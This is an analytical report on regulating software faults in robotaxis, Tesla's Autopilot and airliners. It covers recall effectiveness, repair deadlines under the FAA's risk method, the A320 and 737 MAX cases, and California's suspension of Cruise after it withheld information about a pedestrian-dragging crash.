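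On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts this at nearly three quarters of the company's fleet. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). It will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

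Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair, but this doesn't show how well the repair worked, because the periods before and after it differ so much in length. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, whereas the following year contained roughly 36 weeks of school. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole year, the later period would contain the majority whether the weekly number had fallen by 70% or not fallen at all. The total would help to show how much rarer the incidents became, if at all, but NHTSA has marked it confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

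### Tesla's Autopilot and the question of whether a repair works

NHTSA had already faced a doubtful software repair on a much larger scale. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. Customers own the cars, and the safety system depends partly on drivers' attention, so Tesla could not solve the problem just by correcting how the software drives.

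NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the agency's analysis of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 because it had too little information, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Thirteen of the crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it more than it deserved and did too little to keep them attentive.

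Tesla did not accept this analysis. But after seven weeks of meetings with the agency, it decided on 5 December 2023 to voluntarily recall 2,031,220 vehicles "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, as it wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). It filed the report a week later, on the last of the five working days it had to do so, and planned to start sending out the new software at about the same time. Tesla made no repair before the agency pressed it for one.

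The new software had larger alerts, stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway, and closer monitoring just after the driver turned Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option on, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow noticeably. Previously, the car could hold its speed with nobody steering.

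On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a query into whether the repair worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, with no recorded injuries. The crashes fell into the same three categories as before: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental steering overrides.

NHTSA set out its other doubts in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Its testers had covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The single-pull option was off by default in cars that customers already owned, and drivers could change the setting while driving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had sent out updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turning lanes without making them part of the recall.

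Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the repair failed, since a repair can prevent many crashes without preventing all of them. To measure its effect, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles cars had driven on Autopilot each week with the new software and without it. Tesla sent the update to some cars before others, so the agency could compare the crash rates of cars with and without it over the same weeks. Owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers, which would bias the comparison, but it would still be much better than a count of crashes.

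NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query, more than two and a half years after opening it. Meanwhile, the number of cars Tesla reports having repaired rose from 1,821,966 (90%) in the first quarter of 2024 to 2,007,492 (99%) at the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures are a success for over-the-air updates, which do not require two million owners to book a workshop visit. But they measure only how many cars have the repair, and whether it does any good is still an open question.

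### A limit on use while the repair is unfinished

Waymo's recall for flooded roads was different because the company had no repair to install. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down before driving in. The recall covered every version of the software from March 2022 onwards, so rolling back a recent update would not have fixed the fault.

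The same day, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The 3,791 vehicles stayed in service under this interim remedy while engineers worked on a permanent one.

This is close to the targeted restriction that is preferable once the harm from substitutes is counted. It also took effect much faster than the school-bus hotfix, because the company could change where its cars drove without first fixing their driving.

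However, the fault remained in every car, and an interim remedy like this protects people only as well as the company can predict floods. Water still disabled one car during the storm of November 2026, although it may not have been on the kind of road the recall covered.

An interim remedy can also last a long time. NHTSA's letter told Waymo to describe the permanent repair but set no deadline for finishing it. A developer that loses little business to the restriction may be in no hurry. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo used the same method in November 2026, when it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and took them off freeways until it had a repair.

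The flood recall also makes Waymo's refusal in Austin look less like a technical necessity. The company could evidently restrict its cars by time and place within a day. It chose not to restrict them during school hours because it thought they were already safe enough, and the recall procedure did not require anyone else to agree with that judgment.

### What a recall adds when the repair is already installed

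Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023 after NHTSA's tests found that their Full Self-Driving software did not follow traffic laws well enough. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that month that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update.

He was right that the word "recall" suggests a trip to a workshop. The school-bus recall supports a broader version of his complaint, that the whole procedure has become paperwork. Waymo decided on that recall 15 days after it had finished the repair. The recall led to no changes to the cars and no letters to owners, and it gave the school district nothing it had asked for.

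A company might also conclude that repairing faults openly brings bad headlines, and describe its next safety repair as a routine improvement. NHTSA's questions about Tesla's other updates show that this concern is real. The Waymo hotfix also contained improvements to behaviour around school buses beyond the correction the company reported as the remedy.

But an installed update may not fix the fault adequately. Fortune (2023) reported that Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that Tesla could fix all the problems in Full Self-Driving with new software. If developers could repair such faults without a recall, only they would judge whether the repairs had worked.

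The school-bus report was useful because it committed Waymo to a cause, a remedy and a completion date. Eleven months later, NHTSA used that date, 17 November 2025, to separate the incidents before the repair from those after it. Without the report, the public might never have learned that an update had introduced the fault, and Waymo could have treated each later incident as a new event instead of as evidence about whether it had kept an earlier promise.

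The legal duty matters most after the first update, because a later release can weaken the repair, just as the August release broke the rule about buses. Tesla changed the sensitivity of one of its new attention checks after the recall, and NHTSA included the change in its query under the heading "Remedy Permanence". If the check had been an ordinary feature, Tesla would have had no recall duty to preserve it.

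It is less clear whether the recall made either company act sooner. Waymo's committee approved the hotfix 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation, but the company says it discovered the problem through its own monitoring, and both may have played a part. The pressure on Tesla came from an investigation that lasted more than two years, which the company ended by issuing the recall. Whether recalls make firms more careful in the long run is a question for the wider research on sanctions.

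On balance, the public record and the continuing duty justify the paperwork, which is a small burden for a developer that has really repaired the fault. The progress reports required afterwards are less useful, because they count repaired vehicles, and a company that updates its own fleet before filing can report 100% from the first day. NHTSA would learn more from how often the fault occurred per million miles before and after the update, and it could publish those rates without revealing how the software works. Parents in Austin could then have seen whether the buses' stop arms had become any safer to rely on since September.

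## Setting a deadline for the repair

NHTSA set no deadline for Waymo to finish its repair for flooded roads, but aviation regulators usually set one. When they find an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, they issue an airworthiness directive, an order that specifies the aircraft affected, the fault, the repair and the deadline. The deadline may be a date, a number of flight hours or "before next flight".

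An aircraft that isn't repaired by the deadline automatically loses its right to fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) that nobody may operate an aircraft covered by a directive except as the directive allows, unless the authorities agree to an exemption. The regulator therefore doesn't have to open a new case against an airline that runs late.

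Until the deadline, the fleet stays in service, which avoids most of the harm that a shutdown would cause by pushing people to substitutes. But it is hard to decide how long people should fly on aircraft with a known fault.

### Working out the time allowed

Suppose N aircraft each fly U hours a day, and the fault causes r accidents per flight hour. Over D days,

expected accidents = N × U × r × D

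The regulator chooses a limit, and the deadline is the longest D that keeps the expected accidents below it.

If 6,000 aircraft each fly 8 hours a day, they fly 48,000 hours a day in total. With an invented accident risk from the fault of 1 in 10 million per hour, that is 0.0048 expected accidents a day. If the limit is 0.02 expected accidents in total, or about one chance in 50 of an accident, the fleet reaches it in about 4 days. This assumes that every airline waits until the last day to make the repair. If the airlines repair their aircraft at a steady rate, the average aircraft flies with the fault for only half the period, so the regulator can allow about 8 days.

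The limit allows the equivalent of about four days' flying by the whole unrepaired fleet, and flights made while the repair is being prepared count toward it. If the manufacturer needs two days to write the instructions, the airlines have a little over four days to finish the repairs, because fewer unrepaired aircraft are flying each day, but only if they work at a steady rate.

The deadline depends on the size of the fleet as much as on the danger of the fault. Sixty aircraft with the same fault could fly for more than a year before reaching the limit, even though each passenger would face the same risk as in the fleet of 6,000. A fault in widely copied software can therefore need to be repaired very quickly even if it poses little danger to any one user.

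The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses essentially this calculation. Its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, released as a draft for comment in March 2025, divides r into three parts: how often a triggering event happens, how likely it is to end in an accident, and what share of the people on board such an accident usually kills. An accident that kills half of them counts as half an event. A design error is present in every aircraft all the time, so engineers use the frequency of something else in the chain leading to the accident, such as a sensor failure.

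For aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board, the FAA's limit for the repair period is 0.02 of these weighted events. For larger aircraft, it is three expected deaths, and the two limits are equal at 150 people. If the repair is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight, the limits fall to 0.0067 events or one expected death. In the example, the stricter limit would cut the four days to less than a day and a half.

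A small fleet could stay within these limits and still be very dangerous to its passengers, so the FAA also looks at one person's risk of death per flight hour. If that risk is above 1 in a million, officials should consider urgent action. If it is above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft should not carry commercial passengers for any length of time. The FAA uses the highest figure instead of the average when some part of the fleet is at higher risk than the rest.

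All these limits are guidance. The FAA describes them as the most risk it should accept, and repairs should come sooner wherever practical. The limits also don't determine whether a type of aircraft is grounded. According to the National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022), only the head of the FAA can make that decision, and the agency gives its engineers no specific threshold for it.

A regulator could not simply apply the 0.02 limit to injury crashes by robotaxis. In the invented fleet whose cars crash near roadworks, the fault causes five injury crashes a week and would use up the limit in 40 minutes. The regulator would need to set a limit suited to road traffic and to subtract the crashes that human drivers would have on the same trips. The FAA's method leaves out this substitute harm. The omission matters less for airliners if most passengers on a grounded aircraft can take another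 one.

### The Airbus A320 order of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began to descend without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch. Airbus's analysis showed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

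Airbus alerted the airlines on 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. The directive described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", but in the worst case the fault could make the aircraft exceed its structural limits. Airlines had to replace the affected version of the computer, L104, with an earlier one, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight after 29 November. An unrepaired aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site.

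The FAA issued a matching order without the usual public comment period, and the order bound each American operator on receipt. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 American aircraft, though the agency estimated that only about 550 might need the work. It expected the labour to take three hours and cost $255 per aircraft, but had no figures for parts.

About 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed the change. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that the software change took a few hours at most and that airlines could make it between flights, although older aircraft needed new hardware. The rush disrupted schedules, but aircraft with the right version kept flying. Because the order required the change before the next flight, an airline that was slow to comply lost flights but did not expose its passengers to the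 fault for longer.

The airlines could move this quickly because the repair was a rollback to an earlier version, so nobody had to write and test new code while the aircraft waited. EASA also had to stop the faulty version from coming back, so it prohibited airlines from reinstalling L104 on a repaired aircraft and from converting other aircraft to the vulnerable configuration. In July 2026 it replaced the order with one that also accepts later versions of the computer, so that airlines don't have to stay on the earlier version.

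A rollback is only possible if the earlier version still works with the systems around it, and it can bring back a fault that the update fixed. A regulator should therefore ask what the update was for before ordering a rollback.

Most of the exposure to the A320 fault came before EASA's directive, which was issued 29 days after the JetBlue flight. The directive contains no estimate of the risk, but at the invented rate 6,000 aircraft would have 0.14 expected accidents in those 29 days, seven times the limit. The FAA's method doesn't count this period, because it starts counting only when a review board decides that a repair must be mandatory. Once a rollback is available, a regulator can gain little by shortening the deadline another day, compared with getting the fault diagnosed a week earlier.

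### The Boeing 737 MAX, which had no quick repair

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Investigators found that a new flight-control system called MCAS had pushed the aircraft into a dive, apparently because a sensor sent it faulty data. FlightGlobal (2019) reports that the FAA issued a directive on 7 November requiring airlines to tell pilots about the recovery procedure. The directive did not mention MCAS, and the software remained unchanged.

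On 3 December the FAA used TARAM to estimate the remaining risk. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the analysts assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly, and forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. They expected a repair by July 2019. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between October and March, which brought the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed. That crash and the earlier one killed 346 people in total.

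The committee accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety, but the forecast of 15 crashes assumed that nobody would ever repair MCAS. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, said the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly to require the repair. Boeing said its timetable was fully consistent with the FAA's analysis.

But the timetable looks too slow even on the FAA's forecast. The FAA forecast 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or one per 9,600 aircraft-years, with about 193 deaths each. At that rate, expected deaths across 387 aircraft would reach the three-death limit in the FAA's 2025 draft after about 20 weeks, and the one-death limit for preventing a second accident after about seven, but July was 30 weeks away. This is only a rough check, and the FAA was then using an earlier edition of the handbook.

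The forecast also proved far too optimistic. If it had been right, the chance of another crash in the 14 weeks before the Ethiopian one would have been about 1%. Many more than one pilot in 100 would probably have failed, though the FAA may just have been very unlucky. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

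After the second crash, FAA engineers suggested that there was a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. That is about 0.0048 expected accidents a day, by coincidence the same rate as in the invented fleet, so a limit of 0.02 expected accidents would have allowed about four days of flying. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing was working towards a repair by 12 April, which was a month away. If a repair takes longer than the limit allows, only grounding the fleet keeps the risk within the limit.

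The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after the other major regulators. Officials did not act on the engineers' estimate at first because it lacked detailed flight data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a later review by the US transport department's inspector general concluded that the agency had been waiting for better data and had not overridden an internal recommendation.

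During the 20-month grounding, the FAA worked with Boeing, airlines and other reviewers and identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that Boeing also submitted a new software design that used two flight control computers at once. In November 2020 the FAA replaced the prohibition with an airworthiness directive. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that the directive required the repair "before further flight" and that airlines also had to train their pilots.

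The A320 directive used almost the same words as the 737 MAX directive. Both let each aircraft carry passengers again once it had been repaired, but the A320 repair was ready on the day of the directive, while the 737 MAX repair took 20 months.

### Why deadlines fail

The time allowed is inversely proportional to the estimated risk. If one pilot in ten, rather than one in 100, would have failed to control the 737 MAX, the FAA should have allowed a tenth of the time. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) criticised the agency for comparing single best estimates with its limits and never fully accounting for uncertainty. The 2025 draft recommends that engineers also try high and low values for one or two uncertain inputs. It warns against deliberately cautious estimates, which could divert resources from more serious faults.

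That is a fair concern, but best estimates can be very weak for new software. If the triggering event has never happened, the handbook suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours flown. At the resulting rate, there would have been a 50% chance of seeing no events in that time. The invented fleet would fly 6.93 million hours in 144 days, and if nothing went wrong the estimate would be 1 in 10 million per hour. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the same record is consistent with a true rate more than four times as high, which would shorten the deadline from four days to about one. A regulator could start from the shorter deadline and extend it if the manufacturer produces better evidence.

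When nobody knows the cause, the regulator can't specify a repair, but it can still set a deadline for the diagnosis and restrict use in the meantime. A restriction that removes 90% of the risk would extend the four days to about six weeks, if it works. The FAA's directive of November 2018 was supposed to protect passengers while Boeing repaired MCAS, but it depended on pilots' reactions, which the FAA had overestimated.

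Rushed repairs can also introduce new faults. An ordinary software release made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, and a developer with only a few days will test less. Suppose a repair that is ready in 4 days has a 10% chance of introducing an equally dangerous fault, which then lasts 90 days. The expected exposure is 4 + 9 = 13 days. A better-tested repair that takes 10 days and has a 1% chance of introducing such a fault gives about 11 days. The slower repair is safer overall, but it misses the four-day deadline, so the regulator would have to restrict use until it is ready. If Boeing had met its April target, it might well have delivered a repair without the two-computer design.

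A developer may also have little to lose by being late. An airline can't ignore a directive, but the manufacturer may be able to take its time until the regulator orders a permanent repair. In 2023, smoke entered two 737 MAX aircraft after birds struck their engines. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that the inspector general was still urging the FAA to keep a close watch on the permanent solution. Boeing was meanwhile building more aircraft that would need the repair. A regulator can at least stop a developer from adding copies until the repair is ready. This also keeps the original deadline valid, because the expected harm grows with the number of copies.

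### Staged release and automatic escalation

Installing a repair on a few copies first gives some protection against mistakes made in haste. In the invented fleet, 2% would be 120 aircraft, which fly 1,920 hours in two days. If the repair had introduced a fault that showed up once every 1,000 hours, the airlines would have an 85% chance of seeing it. They would almost certainly miss a rare fault, as with Waymo's school-bus fault. The trial would also use up nearly half of the four-day budget, because the other 98% of the fleet would still be flying with the old fault. A rollback to a version with a long service record also saves time because it has less need of a trial.

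To enforce the deadline, the regulator can write the consequences of missing it into the order. For the robotaxis that crash near roadworks, the developer might have two weeks to repair the fault. If it missed that date, its cars would have to avoid roadworks. After another two weeks it could not add more cars, and after two months it would lose its permit. Each step would take effect without a new investigation, so the developer could not gain time by arguing about whether it was late.

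The drawback is that the steps take effect even when they do more harm than good. In that example, keeping the cars away from roadworks prevents 3.4 injury crashes a week if human drivers cover 80% of the lost miles, whereas stopping the whole fleet adds 24. A developer who knows these figures may doubt that the regulator would carry out the last step. The early steps should therefore deal with the fault itself, and the regulator should stop the whole fleet only if narrower limits don't work or the developer ignores them.

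Escalation can also tempt a developer to release a poor repair to meet the date. Aviation partly addresses this by letting airlines ask the FAA to approve a different way of complying with a directive. A robotaxi regulator could similarly grant extra time in exchange for tighter limits on use, so that the expected harm stays within the original budget.

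## Suspending the permit: Cruise in California

In October 2023 the California DMV took Cruise's entire driverless fleet off the road. Cruise was a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). The suspension is unusually well documented, partly because Cruise published its lawyers' investigation into the company's conduct.

### A smaller fleet, by agreement

The DMV had already tried a milder measure in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine there. The agency said the limit would last until it had finished investigating and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions" (Fox Business, *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*). Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The company also defended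 its record, telling reporters that more than a hundred people die on American roads every day and that it believed its cars clearly made the roads safer (Highways News, *San Francisco*).

Halving the fleet roughly halved the city's exposure to whatever was wrong with the software, but it did not change the risk per mile. The limit also depended on Cruise's consent. By early October the company was asking to expand again, and the DMV's director was scheduled to visit Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet.

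### The collision and the meeting

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk at Fifth and Market streets and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan driver fled. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She was seriously injured.

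After a collision, Cruise's software either moved the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on the kind of impact. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the software had misclassified this collision as a side impact and so pulled the car over. A mapping error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the lawyers' investigation, writes that the car could have travelled up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software classified as a sensor failure.

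By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Employees preparing to brief federal officials that morning called the second movement "the biggest issue".

At 11:30 Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. An engineer played a video and his colleagues waited for questions, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Most of the Cruise employees present later said he had played the full 45-second video, which shows the dragging. The DMV's officials remembered footage that ended with the first stop, and one Cruise employee agreed with them. A forensic search of the engineer's computer didn't settle which version he had played.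 Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that a poor internet connection had kept the officials from seeing the end. But it called the dispute irrelevant, since nobody had told the DMV about the dragging.

City transport, police and fire officials watched the same video that afternoon over a working connection. They asked almost immediately whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. An employee who had attended the DMV meeting said something like "we dodged a bullet", according to one interviewee.

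According to Luu's notes, Cruise's safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet on 3 October, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no. Cruise's driverless cars kept driving for three more weeks with a fault that the company's leaders knew had caused one of them to drag someone along the road.

### Two orders, each with two findings

On 24 October the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits with immediate effect, one for deployment (commercial service) and one for testing without a driver. It based each suspension on one finding about the cars and another about the company's candour.

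| Permit | Finding about the cars | Finding about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Section 228.20(b)(6): the vehicles are not safe for the public's operation | Section 228.20(b)(3): the manufacturer misrepresented safety information |
| Driverless testing | Section 227.42(c): public safety requires an immediate suspension | Section 227.42(b)(5): an act or omission made the testing an unreasonable risk to the public |

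The car at Fifth and Market was in commercial service, so the DMV had to explain why it was stopping the test cars too. In its companion order, the California DMV (2023) said the car's behaviour raised concerns that the driverless test vehicles also lacked the ability to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It considered their continued operation an unreasonable risk until it could decide whether they were safe. The DMV was treating the cars as identical copies, so that one car's behaviour was evidence about the others, before anyone had established which software the test cars were running or how often the fault would appear. It worded the point cautiously, writing that the second movement indicated that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely.

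The DMV's findings on disclosure were firmer. It wrote that Cruise had failed to disclose a manoeuvre that increased the risk of further injury, and that the omission hindered the agency's ability to judge the cars' safety in good time. The DMV treated the omission as misrepresentation and did not need to prove that anyone meant to deceive it.

New software could fix the safety problem but not Cruise's failure to disclose information. The DMV's questions covered both. Most were about engineering, such as the root cause of the dragging and how Cruise had tested its changes. The DMV also asked why the company had not shared complete, unedited data at the start and what it had changed to ensure that it would in future.

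The 2023 regulations gave the California DMV a fast and very broad power to suspend permits. Cruise could request a hearing within five days for the deployment permit and 60 days for the testing permit, but a request would not pause either suspension. Police could impound any car that drove in violation of the suspensions. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the agency listed suspending or revoking permits as its options in a case of unreasonable risk, and said there was "no set time for a suspension". It could narrow the sanction only by choosing which permits to suspend, and it left Cruise free to test cars with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel ready to take over. The DMV's 2026 rules allow narrower orders, such as the one that kept Waymo off freeways.

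Cruise also lost its authority to carry passengers. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the CPUC said that this authority lapsed along with the DMV permit, and that the commission could keep it suspended even if the DMV lifted its own suspension. Cruise therefore needed both agencies' approval before it could sell rides in California again.

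Neither agency could stop Cruise's cars in Arizona or Texas. Cruise stopped them itself on 26 October, when it paused driverless operations everywhere, presenting this as a way to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It later stopped supervised testing and ordinary driving by its staff, neither of which the DMV had prohibited.

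### From suspension to closure

Cruise filed a recall on 2 November covering 950 copies of its driverless software. By then it had written an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October, and had installed it on its supervised test cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the driverless cars would get the update before they returned to service, but they never returned.

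In December Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. Nine people, including senior leaders in the legal, government affairs and safety teams, left over the company's response to the crash. Vogt also left. The job cuts made it harder to find out what had happened. Two remote workers had told an internal review what they saw or heard on the night of the crash, and one said that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts only after the layoffs. When it contacted the two workers, one declined an interview and the other did not reply.

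In its January 2024 report, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The firm did not find that employees had set out to mislead officials. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and had not interviewed the regulators.

Three authorities penalized Cruise. The CPUC calculated that the company had withheld a full account for 15 days, and objected to a blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000, then agreed in June 2024 to pay $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days. SFist (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.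 NBC Bay Area reported that the passenger permit stayed suspended, with no date for its return.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The company's first two written reports, due one day and ten days after the crash, had left out the dragging, even though Cruise had sent the agency the full video on 3 October. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.

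The criminal case ended in November, when the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors deferred the charge for three years. Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, ten months earlier, had covered both Cruise's briefings and its paperwork, but the company had now admitted to a crime over one of the written reports.

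These three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. According to The Verge Today's *Cruise robotaxi criminal fine falsify report pedestrian* (2024), Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, or roughly $2.1 million every 11 hours. Not all of that loss came from the suspension, since a company developing robotaxis spends heavily long before it earns much. But whatever share did was probably a far heavier punishment than the fines.

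Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, almost seven months after the suspension. In December GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Eighteen months earlier, GM's chief executive had repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion of revenue a year by 2030, according to Insurance Journal. When NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2025, it noted that Cruise had ceased business operations.

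The suspension clearly contributed to the closure. It cut off Cruise's revenue in its home city and gave Waymo a year there with little competition. But no regulator had ordered Cruise to stop operating in Texas or Arizona, or told GM to stop funding it. A richer or more patient owner might have waited, and GM might have given up on such an expensive business even without the crash.

### Whether the suspension reduced harm

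The suspension prevented the same fault from causing another dragging in California. The benefit depends on how often the fault would have recurred. After searching its driving data and running simulations for three weeks, Cruise estimated that the fault would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 5 million miles. Even at one collision every 10 million miles, this fault alone would have been about half as dangerous as ordinary human driving.

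Cruise produced that estimate itself, soon after withholding information, so the DMV had good reason not to rely on it. The estimate also covers only one fault, while the net-harm formula requires the fleet's total rate of harm. There is little public evidence on that rate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, but Quinn Emanuel's report describes the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving.

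Neither count shows whether Cruise's cars were better or worse than human drivers. At the rate in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 1.7 crashes that injure a pedestrian in 5 million miles. Even if all three injuries NHTSA counted happened within those miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have at least that many about a quarter of the time. The human rate is also a rough benchmark, because it averages several cities and San Francisco's streets are harder to drive than most.

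The suspension's effect on safety also depends on what Cruise's passengers used instead, which no one seems to have measured. Some could have taken a Waymo. If most of them did, the suspension probably reduced harm, because Waymo's rate of serious crashes is far below that of human drivers, but it may have increased harm if most of them went to human drivers.

The suspension probably had little effect in either direction, because the fleet was small. Cruise also had a repair ready nine days later. If the fleet had driven half a million miles in those nine days, about a tenth of its lifetime total, the fault would have caused at most 0.05 expected collisions. Once the repair was made, keeping the cars off the road could reduce harm only if they had other serious faults, or if the DMV could not trust Cruise to report the next one.

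### Whether it made Cruise safer

Cruise corrected the software, but it might have done so without the suspension. It began investigating immediately after the crash and finished reviewing the driving data on 23 October, the day before the DMV acted. NHTSA had opened an investigation a week earlier. Cruise had also repaired faults before under much less pressure, including one that it fixed without a suspension. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 23E-029, the company said that its software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, and that an update installed on every affected car on 25 March 2023 had fixed the problem.

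The suspension more plausibly led Cruise to stop the cars while it investigated. Cruise's leaders had refused to ground the fleet on 3 October, but they grounded it nationwide two days after the order. Cruise gave two reasons, the DMV's decision and a new risk estimate that it completed on the day of the pause. Both may have mattered, but a collision with a known cause had not persuaded the leaders to ground the fleet three weeks earlier, which suggests that the order did matter.

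Cruise's pause may also have led to broader improvements. In August 2024 the company recalled 1,194 copies of its software because it could make cars brake unexpectedly and be hit from behind (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 24E-067). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) limits the recall to versions from before supervised driving restarted in May, which suggests that Cruise had dealt with the problem while its cars were parked. It might have taken longer if it had also been running a taxi service.

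Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer and replaced many of the people who had dealt with regulators. It reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. These changes had several causes, including the federal investigations and GM's own alarm, and some were only promises of better conduct. Cutting a quarter of the staff could just as easily have made the company less safe, by removing people who understood the system.

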